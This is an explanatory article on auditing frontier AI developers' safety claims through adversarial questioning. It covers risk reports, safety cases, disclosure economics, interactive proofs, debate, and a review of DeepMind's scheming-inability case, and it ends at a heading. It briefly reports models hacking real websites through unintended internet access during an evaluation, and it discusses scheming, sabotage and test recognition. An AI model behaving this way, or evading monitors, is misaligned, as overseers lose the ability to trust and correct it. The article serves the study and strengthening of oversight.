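# Adversarial questioning of AI developers as a way to audit their safety claims

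## What developers claim about safety and how the claims are questioned

Adversarial questioning is a way of auditing what an AI company publishes about the safety of its models. An outsider looks for the step in the company's written argument that is most likely to fail, and puts questions about it to the people who wrote the argument or who run the systems it describes. Universities have long examined doctoral candidates in much this way, and drug regulators convene expert panels to question manufacturers. The practice is new in AI, and much of the public record concerns one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one outside reviewer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

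Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make safety claims, which are statements that the risk from a model or a practice is below some level. The claims discussed here concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the research its developer assigns it. Outsiders can rarely check these claims directly, because the training details, safeguards and usage logs are all inside the company.

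### The documents

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which gives the model's results on tests of ability and behaviour. Many developers also have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that lists the abilities they would consider dangerous and the precautions they plan to take if a model shows them. A model can be unsafe even if its developer follows this policy, since the policy may set its thresholds for danger in the wrong place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that developers should also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

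Anthropic publishes risk reports, which differ slightly from safety cases and present its argument for how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they chose the name because "safety case" might imply that the company had achieved some level of risk fixed in advance, whereas they were estimating whatever level existed. A critic of a risk report therefore has to start by showing that the estimate is wrong, instead of trying to show that the risk exceeds a set level, as a critic of a safety case can.

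Since February 2026, Anthropic's own policy has required these reports every three to six months. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covered all the company's models, including those used only internally, and their safeguards. The company rated the danger of sabotage by a model, and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the danger from automated research "very low" and the danger from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that the benefits of its work justified continuing.

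By August, Anthropic had raised the first of these ratings, its estimate for misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend), from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also admitted that it was less certain about the abilities of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement. Such ratings are judgements of the kind that a questioner tries to obtain.

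### How a safety case holds together

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system is covered, in which setting and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims which, if all true, show that it is met. The evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smaller claims. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

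In an invented example, a company wants to sell a model named Larch through its website for one year. It aims for Larch to give almost no useful help to anyone trying to make a chemical weapon.

1. A filter checks every request and stops nearly all the dangerous ones. *Evidence: it stopped 4,990 of 5,000 dangerous test requests.* **(load-bearing)**
2. Larch itself refuses most dangerous requests. *Evidence: with the filter off, it refused 3,500 of the same 5,000.*
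3. Staff notice misuse. *Evidence: a log of weekly checks on suspicious accounts.*

A claim is load-bearing if the conclusion would change were it false. If the second claim were false and Larch refused nothing, the filter would still let through only two dangerous requests in a thousand. If the first claim were false, Larch would answer three hundred in a thousand, and a weekly check would come too late for many of them. A critic with limited time should therefore examine the first claim. The test behind it measured how well the filter stops the requests that reach it, but no evidence shows that every request does.

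Real arguments are longer but have the same structure. The misalignment section in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist in a model without the company's knowledge. Four subclaims support it: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, an analysis of the current models' training, and an assessment of their behaviour. Among other limitations, the company concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would weaken the fourth subclaim, because good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model detects that it is being tested. The seventh claim is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. No test of a model can establish this, and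 it is a natural claim for outsiders to question.

The type of argument also affects how much an outsider can check alone. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments into four types, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber has not stolen a diamond: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he is honest (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is secure (deference). They expect developers to move from the first type towards the last as models grow stronger. An outsider with access to a model can test for inability. Control is harder to check from outside because it depends on whether the developer's safeguards work, and the people who know this are the developer's employees. Larch's safety case is mostly a control argument.

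### Why the author is easily convinced

The people who write these documents work for the company that wants to use or sell the model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer, who also answer for the company's commercial success, normally decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may do next. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

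Confirmation bias, as well as money, can distort safety claims. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons for thinking so, and may stop looking once the argument seems complete. Buhl and colleagues consider it a core lesson from other industries that safety cases suffer badly from this bias unless a capable body reviews them. Clymer and colleagues add, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that safety arguments often leave out whole considerations and that reviewers may not notice. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

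An honest author can also be wrong about the company's own systems. In its February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In August it disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, and it downgraded its February verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As in the Larch example, the original claim did not say that the filters covered every exchange. Someone could have asked in February which traffic did not pass through them. That would have helped only if someone at the company knew the answer or checked, though a direct question would have given them a reason to check.

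It still makes sense for developers to write the document, because they know far more about their models than anyone else and an outsider could not write it without them. But they also have the most reason to find its argument convincing. Questioning is an attempt to get this knowledge without the bias.

### Testing, reading and asking

People use "outside evaluation" to mean three activities, which catch different problems. One is testing the model, which means giving it tasks or attacks and observing what it does. A tester who sent Larch a thousand dangerous requests through the website could check the filter's success rate there, but would learn nothing about requests sent by other routes.

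Document review means assessing a safety claim from written material alone, with no answers from the developer. A careful reader of the Larch case would see that nothing supports the word "every" and could mark the claim as unproven, but could not tell whether the company forgot to include the evidence or never had any. One published example is the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR using only Anthropic's internal report.

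Examiners start by asking a developer's staff about whatever its safety document leaves unclear. For example, an examiner might ask the engineer who runs a filter which requests skip it. If the engineer names requests from the contractors' tool, the examiner can ask how many contractors there are. This second question depends on the first answer, so nobody could have put it in the document beforehand.

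Such questioning takes three main forms.

| Form | Who asks | Who answers | What goes on record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team review | Critics with the task of refuting the argument | The argument's authors, mostly in writing | The critique and the replies | Whether the argument survives, and which claims fell |
| Oral examination | One or more examiners who have studied the document | The author, in person | The examiners' report, sometimes a transcript | Acceptance, acceptance after corrections, or rejection |
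| Panel hearing | A panel of outside experts, often with time for the public | A team from the company | A public transcript, without trade secrets | Advice to a regulator, often by vote |

In a red-team review, the reviewers attack the argument, although "red-teaming" in AI more often means attacking a model to make it misbehave. The oral examination is modelled on the thesis defence, in which examiners question a doctoral candidate about the submitted thesis. The hearing is modelled on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In practice the forms mix. For example, a panel may send written questions first, and a red team may ask for a meeting.

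### How the idea came into AI

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed that a group of outside experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case, so that a regulator would in effect put the AI system on trial. They hoped for several exchanges between the sides and for deliberation in person, citing FDA committees as an example. They also wanted regulators to fund the critics, so that at least as much expert effort would go into challenging the safety case as into defending it. Buhl and colleagues took up the suggestion that October, and added that a developer could commission an independent review for its own board. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Their objection is a reason for caution about adding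 a second document, but a weaker reason against asking developers to defend the safety cases they have written.

In October 2025, Anthropic published its pilot risk report together with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR (2025), which had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR has also reviewed later reports. In early 2026 it ran its own pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

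Anthropic's duty to undergo outside review remains narrow. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, has been able to request a review in other cases, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. The company writes that it expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions", but it does not commit to answering any particular question.

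### What counts as a catch

Questioning takes up both sides' time, so it has to reveal things that a careful reader of the documents would not find. It does this when it brings out a fact, a fault or a commitment that was not in the documents and that changes the assessment.

In Larch's case, the fact would be that contractors' requests skip the filter. A fault is a flaw in the reasoning that shows when the author tries to defend it. If asked why a weekly check is often enough, the author might have no answer or might contradict the first claim. A commitment is a new promise from the company, such as putting the contractors' tool behind the filter within a month and confirming in writing that it has done so.

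Questioning contributes to an audit only if it reveals something that was not in the documents and changes the assessment. If an exemption for contractors was in an appendix that the examiner had skipped, the examiner could have found it by reading. An interesting answer does not count if it leaves the risk rating, the reviewer's confidence and the terms of use unchanged. An engineer may explain a sound safeguard badly out of nervousness, or a faulty one fluently, so the quality of the explanation does not show whether the safeguard works.

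Reviewers could best apply the test by writing a verdict from the documents alone, asking their questions, then writing a second verdict and explaining each difference. Published reviews seldom allow this comparison, because reviewers who can question a company's staff usually also receive more documents. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. The pilot has the same problem. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both review teams led to substantial revisions to their account of how a model could cause harm, and to changes in how the company trains its models. These are the right kind of changes, but the reviewers had also seen evidence that was not in the report, and the company's summary does not separate what they learned by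 asking questions from what they learned by reading more.

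## When an unforeseen question reveals more than a prepared document

Economists have studied when a better-informed party who wants to be believed will volunteer bad news, and computer scientists have studied how a questioner with little computing power can catch a liar who has a great deal of it. Few of them had AI companies in mind, but their results show what an examiner needs before questioning a developer can reveal more than reading its documents.

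### Silence as bad news

If a developer publishes its good test results and leaves out the bad ones, a well-known economic argument implies that careful readers would not be fooled. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If he promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year, and economists call it unravelling.

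Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* goes through the steps using the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their averages, an employer will guess 2.9 for everyone else. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs. Once they do, the guess for the rest falls to 2.45, more students come forward, and so on down to the bottom of the class.

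Grossman assumes that the seller cannot lie, that claims are easy to check, and that buyers know the seller has the information. If safety claims met these conditions, readers could treat every missing result as a failed test, and developers would publish everything without being asked. But with AI, readers often don't know whether the developer has the information. If Larch's company gives no figure for how well its filter handles the contractors' tool, the company may have a bad result or may never have measured it.

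In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news whose release would not harm the business. One explanation, which Smith sets out, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any news. A manager who has no news cannot credibly prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

Some numbers show how much room this leaves. Let a test of a safeguard give a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and let p be the chance, in readers' eyes, that the developer never ran it. A developer with a result publishes it only if the score beats what readers would guess from silence. The cut-off T is the score at which the two are equal, and in this case Smith's general formula reduces to

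T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

If the chance p that a developer never ran the test is one in four, the disclosure threshold T is about 33. Every developer with a lower score stays silent, and half of the silent developers never ran the test. Readers estimate a score of 33 for each silent developer, including one whose safeguard scored 5. Even if p is only one in a hundred, developers with scores below 9 can still hide them by staying silent.

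An examiner can split up the silent group by asking, "Did you run this test?" A developer that did not run it says no, and the examiner can ask it to do so. A developer that did run it has to say yes, provided that a false answer would hurt it more than the bad result. After that, refusing to give the score looks like the apple seller's silence, and the unravelling can start again. A safety case could say "we did not run this test", but no document can list every test that was not run, so readers rarely hold a single omission against the developer. A question about one test makes the developer say whether it ran that test.

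Developers also have good reasons to stay silent. A detailed account of a filter's weak spots would help attackers, and some results would help competitors. Smith shows that the unravelling also stops when disclosure harms the developer. If everyone knows that developers ran the test, but publishing a score harms them as much as losing ten points would, those with scores below 20 will withhold them. A confidential meeting reduces that harm, so an examiner may get an answer there that the developer would never publish.

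Smith cites a study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina which found that managers on conference calls sometimes decline questions about amounts of money, places and times. In other settings, managers disclose more bad news than these models of disclosure can explain, perhaps because they worry about lawsuits or their reputation. An omission from a safety case is therefore a good reason to ask about the missing information, but only weak evidence that the developer is concealing something.

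### What the questioner has to know

A buyer can be suspicious of an unlabelled box of apples only if he knows that sellers usually count them. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* examines a decision-maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision. If the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and what those people want, competition between them may not be needed to bring out the relevant information. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough.

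This makes it harder to audit a developer simply by hiring a critic to argue against it, because someone still has to notice what both sides leave out. Even a sceptical reader won't notice that the test result for a contractors' tool is missing if he has never heard of the tool. An examiner needs to know how AI companies route requests, which tests are usual, and which admissions would be damaging for this company. Open questions, such as which requests skip the filter, partly make up for gaps in the examiner's knowledge, because the engineer who answers may know of a category the examiner hadn't considered.

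Even a well-informed examiner cannot verify everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses the extreme case of a listener who can check only one of two facts. An employer wants to hire a worker who did well enough on average in two earlier jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. In the paper's example, performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer should hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1.

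If the employer ignores the worker, his best rule is to check one job and hire if the number is at least ½, which is wrong a quarter of the time. He does better to let the worker name the job to check and to hire if its number is at least ⅔, which cuts the error rate to one in six. The remaining mistakes fall into three equal groups. Someone with 0.6 in both jobs deserves the post but is rejected because neither number reaches ⅔. Someone with 0.7 in the first job and 0.1 in the second is hired undeservedly, and so is someone with the reverse. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule has a lower error rate.

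The worker can lie without penalty, and everything he says serves his own interest. The employer can still use what he says to decide where to look. The bar has to be higher than ½ because he will choose his better job. Likewise, an examiner who lets a developer choose which safeguard to inspect should demand more of it than of one the examiner picks.

A fixed rule works badly when the claim is about how two facts relate. In another of their examples, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. One testimony alone doesn't show whether the two conflict. If each witness tells one of three possible stories and all nine pairs are equally likely, the judge decides wrongly in two cases out of nine under the best fixed rule. The judge can do better by making the lawyer state what each witness said, then tossing a coin to decide which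 witness to investigate. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misreport one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. This lowers the expected number of wrong decisions to one and a half in nine.

Larch's company might claim that its two main safeguards fail on different requests, so that Larch refuses the dangerous requests that the filter misses. The examiner could ask for a list of each safeguard's failures and then verify one list, chosen by coin toss.

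### Proof by unpredictable questions

The coin helps the judge because the lawyer has to commit himself before it lands. Computer scientists have built a theory of proof on the same idea. The reader of an ordinary proof, like someone reviewing documents, "may not toss coins or speak, but only listen and verify" (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1986, *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*). In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

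The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. *Lecture 12* (Sudan and Sastry, 2003) defines two graphs as isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can write down the relabelling. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. Twenty points can be relabelled in more than two quintillion ways, and the computer scientists who devised the protocol in the 1980s knew of no short written proof that would work for every pair.

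Suppose that the prover says graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, they play another round with a new coin toss and a new shuffle.

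If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always work out which one the verifier shuffled. If they are, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and no amount of computing power can recover the coin toss. A cheating prover has to guess, and passes the round with probability ½. Since the tosses are independent, the chance of passing k rounds is 1/2^k, which is about one in a thousand after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, connects the protocol to the example of someone who says a plant-based burger tastes different from beef. That person can prove it by telling the two apart blindfolded, but could hardly prove it in writing.

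The protocol depends on the prover not knowing the result of the coin toss. A cheat who could see the coin would pass every round, and so would one who had worked out that the verifier always alternates between A and B. According to the lecture notes *Computational Complexity*, interaction in general adds no power if the verifier is deterministic. If the prover can predict every question, he can write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier learns as much by reading it as by asking. Similarly, a developer who has seen a questionnaire many times can prepare the answers in advance, so asking the questions reveals no more than a prepared document would.

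Random questions potentially make the range of provable statements much larger. According to the lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs*, it covers every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

The questioner does not always need to keep the coin tosses secret afterwards. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that a verifier who tosses coins in full view can check the same kinds of statement, using a different protocol with about two extra rounds. The prover must still be unable to predict the next toss when he answers. An examiner can therefore announce which claims will be checked, as long as the developer can no longer change the safety case.

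### Checking part of a safety case

In a hypothetical safety case, the conclusion depends on 20 claims, 2 of which are false. An examiner has time to check 5, picked at random, and recognises a false claim whenever she checks one. The chance that all 5 are true is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16, or about 55%, so she has about a 45% chance of catching at least one false claim. With 10 checks, the chance is 76%. These chances are much lower if she recognises only half of the false claims she checks.

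| Claims checked, out of 20 | Chance of a catch, perfect examiner | Chance of a catch, examiner who misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% |
| 16 | 97% | 64% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |

Ten checks by the fallible examiner are about as useful as five by the perfect one, so an examiner short of time may do better to check five claims thoroughly than to skim ten.

If the developer knows in advance which five of its twenty claims the examiner will check, her chance of finding a false one can fall to zero. The developer can make sure that those five are sound, or reword them until they are, and leave the false claims among the other fifteen. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because staff who know that an examiner always asks about the filter will naturally spend their time on it.

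A good examiner starts with the claims that look weak or matter most. But developers may find it easy to guess which ones she will pick, particularly if she has published earlier reviews, so it makes sense to reserve a few checks for claims chosen at random.

Clean results should reassure her less than one might expect. Suppose she initially thought the case was equally likely to contain two false claims or none. After five perfect checks that found nothing, she should still put the chance of two false claims at 36%, and after ten, at 19%.

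### Vague claims and honest mistakes

Safety claims are rarely as definite as the claim that two graphs are isomorphic. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" could be consistent with almost any single discovery about its models. Grossman noticed the same difficulty with doctors. A patient cannot verify that someone is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it is unclear what "best" means, but a full account of the doctor's contribution to the field might take years of medical training to follow. Safety cases can also be too vague to verify or too technical to follow, sometimes both on the same page. An examiner may therefore use her first questions to make a claim precise enough to disprove. For example, "staff notice misuse" could become "staff review every suspicious account within seven days", which one late review would refute.

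The prover in the protocol also knows the truth about the graphs, whereas a developer may be sincerely wrong. If nobody at Larch's company realises that contractors' requests skip the filter, every engineer will say that the filter covers everything, and no penalty for lying will change the answer. Asking more people does not help much, because the figure of 1/2^k depends on a new coin toss in every round, and ten colleagues who learned the same mistake from the same diagram will all give the same wrong answer.

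The remedy is to ask for records that could show the company is mistaken. The examiner could pick an hour at random from the past year and ask for the filter's record of every request that reached Larch in that hour, along with the separate record of Larch's replies. If there are more replies than filtered requests, the company has to explain the difference. Because the company doesn't know which hour the examiner will pick, it can prepare only by checking every hour, which is what the examiner wants it to do.

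### Flaws that neither side can find

In the cases so far, the developer either knew where the fault was or could have found it by looking. Research on debate has found a worse case. Debate is a proposed method for training AI models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue for different answers, the dispute narrows step by step, and a human judge decides only the small point at the end.

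*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large piece of software that one model has written and another is reviewing. The reviewer objects that a function gives a wrong value, and the coder traces the function line by line. The reviewer then objects to a line that relies on a third-party library. The coder cites the library's manual, and the reviewer replies that the company has installed a different version. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the software. A skilled examiner questions a safety case in much the same way, narrowing the dispute to a fact that a judge can check.

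*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials in which people debated physics problems before human judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

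Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that cryptographers built to be extremely hard to factor. Quick tests show that it has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that no factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. The opponent knows that at least one of these is false but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust proofs of that shape. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked much like honest ones.

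They also give a purely logical recipe for defending a false statement F. The cheat chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these two claims is wrong. Each claim can be split again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one error. An examiner who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. More rounds therefore help the cheat, unlike in the graph protocol, where each round halves the cheat's chance of escape.

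A company could produce a safety case with a hidden flaw without meaning to. Staff who already believe the conclusion tend to add whatever steps it needs, each of them plausible. If the case has 200 steps and one is wrong, an examiner who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The staff may not be able to find it either, in which case questioning them will not reveal it.

### Cross-examination and its limits

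Barnes and Christiano had more success in dealing with vagueness. Debaters in their trials would make an ambiguous statement early on and later claim whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced cross-examination. When a model makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the model at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate and so cannot choose its answers to suit what came later. This either exposes a contradiction, if the debater had no settled meaning, or gives the opponent a definite claim to attack.

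For human debaters, who can't be copied, Barnes and Christiano suggest bringing in a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and asking them to explain what it meant. An examiner could test a safety case in a similar way by separately asking two of the people who wrote it what "every request" covers. If one includes requests from the contractors' tool and the other does not, the claim was too unclear to support any conclusion.

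But cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater can explain every step clearly, answer consistently, and still not know which step is false. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this, and concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make them fail.

### Estimating instead of locating

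Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem by changing the critic's task. In their protocol, a prover breaks its claim into subclaims, as before. The critic, whom they call the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than pick out the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim where the estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judge can settle the last question. The prover earns points in proportion to the errors it correctly identifies.

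Suppose a prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over the questions, an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation, although that amount grows very fast with the number of subclaims at each level.

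The drawback is that honest provers can count on winning only if their argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. The case for a drug is stable if two-thirds of studies support it, because the majority survives unless about a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument with forty steps that all have to hold is much less stable. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 45% chance. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when the argument is correct.

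This is a mathematical result about an idealised debate, and it assumes the human judge's answers are correct. An early version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, which has since been corrected. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, but says the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

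An examiner can use the rule without the mathematics. She can write down how likely she thinks each claim the safety case depends on is to be true, and ask the developer which of her figures are too low, and why. If the developer cannot show that any of them are, and her figures do not support the conclusion that the system is safe, she can reject the safety case without having found the flaw, because the developer bears the burden of proof. Some safe systems would fail such an examination. Their developers could respond by strengthening the argument. Larch's company, told that "every request" has a 70% chance of being true, could add a second filter on Larch's replies, wherever the requests came from, so that its case no longer depended on the word "every".

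## Red-team review of the written safety argument

Red-team reviewers usually look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. If an examiner only gives the phrase "every request" a 70% chance of being true, Larch's company doesn't learn what is wrong with it.

### Where an argument can fail

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it without showing that it is false. An undercutting defeater can concern either the evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. Larch's company claims that its filter checks every request and stops nearly all the dangerous ones, citing a test in which it stopped 4,990 of 5,000. A critic could attack the claim itself, the test evidence,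 or the step from that evidence to the claim.

| Target | Example of a defeater | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Logs show contractors' requests reaching Larch without passing through the filter | Change the system or withdraw the claim |
| The evidence | The testers counted a request as stopped whenever the filter crashed | Repeat the test |
| The inference | The company replaced the filter with a new version after the test | Test the new version, or show that the change made no difference |

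Only the first defeater shows that the claim is false. With the other two, the filter may be as good as the company believes, but the company has not shown it. This lack of support is enough to defeat a safety case but not a risk report, because undermining an estimate of "very low" risk does not show that the true risk is higher.

A critic can often find flaws in the evidence or the inference by reading closely, but a rebuttal usually needs an outside fact. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critique of the company's August report, uses both approaches. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model. Mowshowitz replied that in one evaluation models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This counts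 against the general assurance that Anthropic would notice, though it does not prove that the monitoring would fail.

His other objection was to an inconsistency within the argument itself. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported an overall risk rating of "very low", although it chose "low" to be cautious. But its eighth claim rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

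A developer has to respond when a critic raises a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a defeater against the evidence for a claim that a company's monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken or change the system to reduce the problem. If it can do neither, it may be able to present the doubt as a residual risk, which the people approving the system must accept if they want to use it. There is no general rule for how much residual doubt is too much, so the developer and its reviewers have to set a threshold for each system.

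### Assurance 2.0 and the counter-case

These options come from Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out in *Assurance 2.0*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that such a case contains claims, evidence, arguments that connect them, and side claims that justify the connections. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. A critic who rejects the conclusion then has to reject at least one of those claims, which gives the two sides a specific claim to argue about.

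A finished case also records the defeaters its authors have answered. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. To counter confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors and reviewers to search actively for defeaters, partly by writing counter-cases.

A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case fails or that the system is unsafe. The "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 is one example. A counter-case is useful because a developer can often answer objections when they are raised separately. If a critic says that Larch's filter test is out of date, the company can reply that Larch also refuses dangerous requests by itself. If another critic says that Larch refuses only 70% of them, the company can point to the filter. A counter-case that combines the two objections rules out both replies, because the company has no current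 evidence about the filter and the refusals are too weak to make up for that.

A counter-case can contain mistakes too, so the developer needs a chance to respond. Tangming Yuan and Tim Kelly developed a form of review by dialogue, in which a proponent defends the safety argument and an opponent challenges it, taking turns under agreed rules. In such a review of Larch's case, the opponent might ask what supports the word "every". The proponent would have to offer support, which the opponent could then challenge, or give up the word. A critic could make the same objection in writing, but the developer would be free to ignore it.

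### The review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) is one of the most detailed published reviews of an AI safety case, but the review ended after one round. It applied Assurance 2.0 to a Google DeepMind paper arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

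DeepMind's argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, as shown by its poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

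The conclusion follows if both steps are true, so the reviewers had to find fault with one of the steps or with the conclusion's scope.

The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Then they checked the scope of the main claim, modeled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, examined the logic and evidence, and built counter-cases. They later found that their first lists, taken together, already contained many of the problems that the structured review developed. Members with more experience in AI and safety engineering had spotted more problems on that first reading.

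A few early doubts were never fully analyzed. One was that DeepMind called its case an inability argument although it depended on human oversight. In the stolen diamond analogy, this is like arguing that the robber can't steal the diamond, but only because the guards would stop anyone except a master thief, so the diamond's safety depends on the guards as well as the robber.

The reviewers checked the logic and listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already mentioned. One new defeater was that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. DeepMind stated in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it discussed only harm through scheming inside the company. Another was that the tests mostly examined the model alone. The reviewers identified eleven components of the system, including the model's memory, the software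 that gives it instructions and the staff who check its work, and DeepMind had tested one of them.

#### Counter-examples

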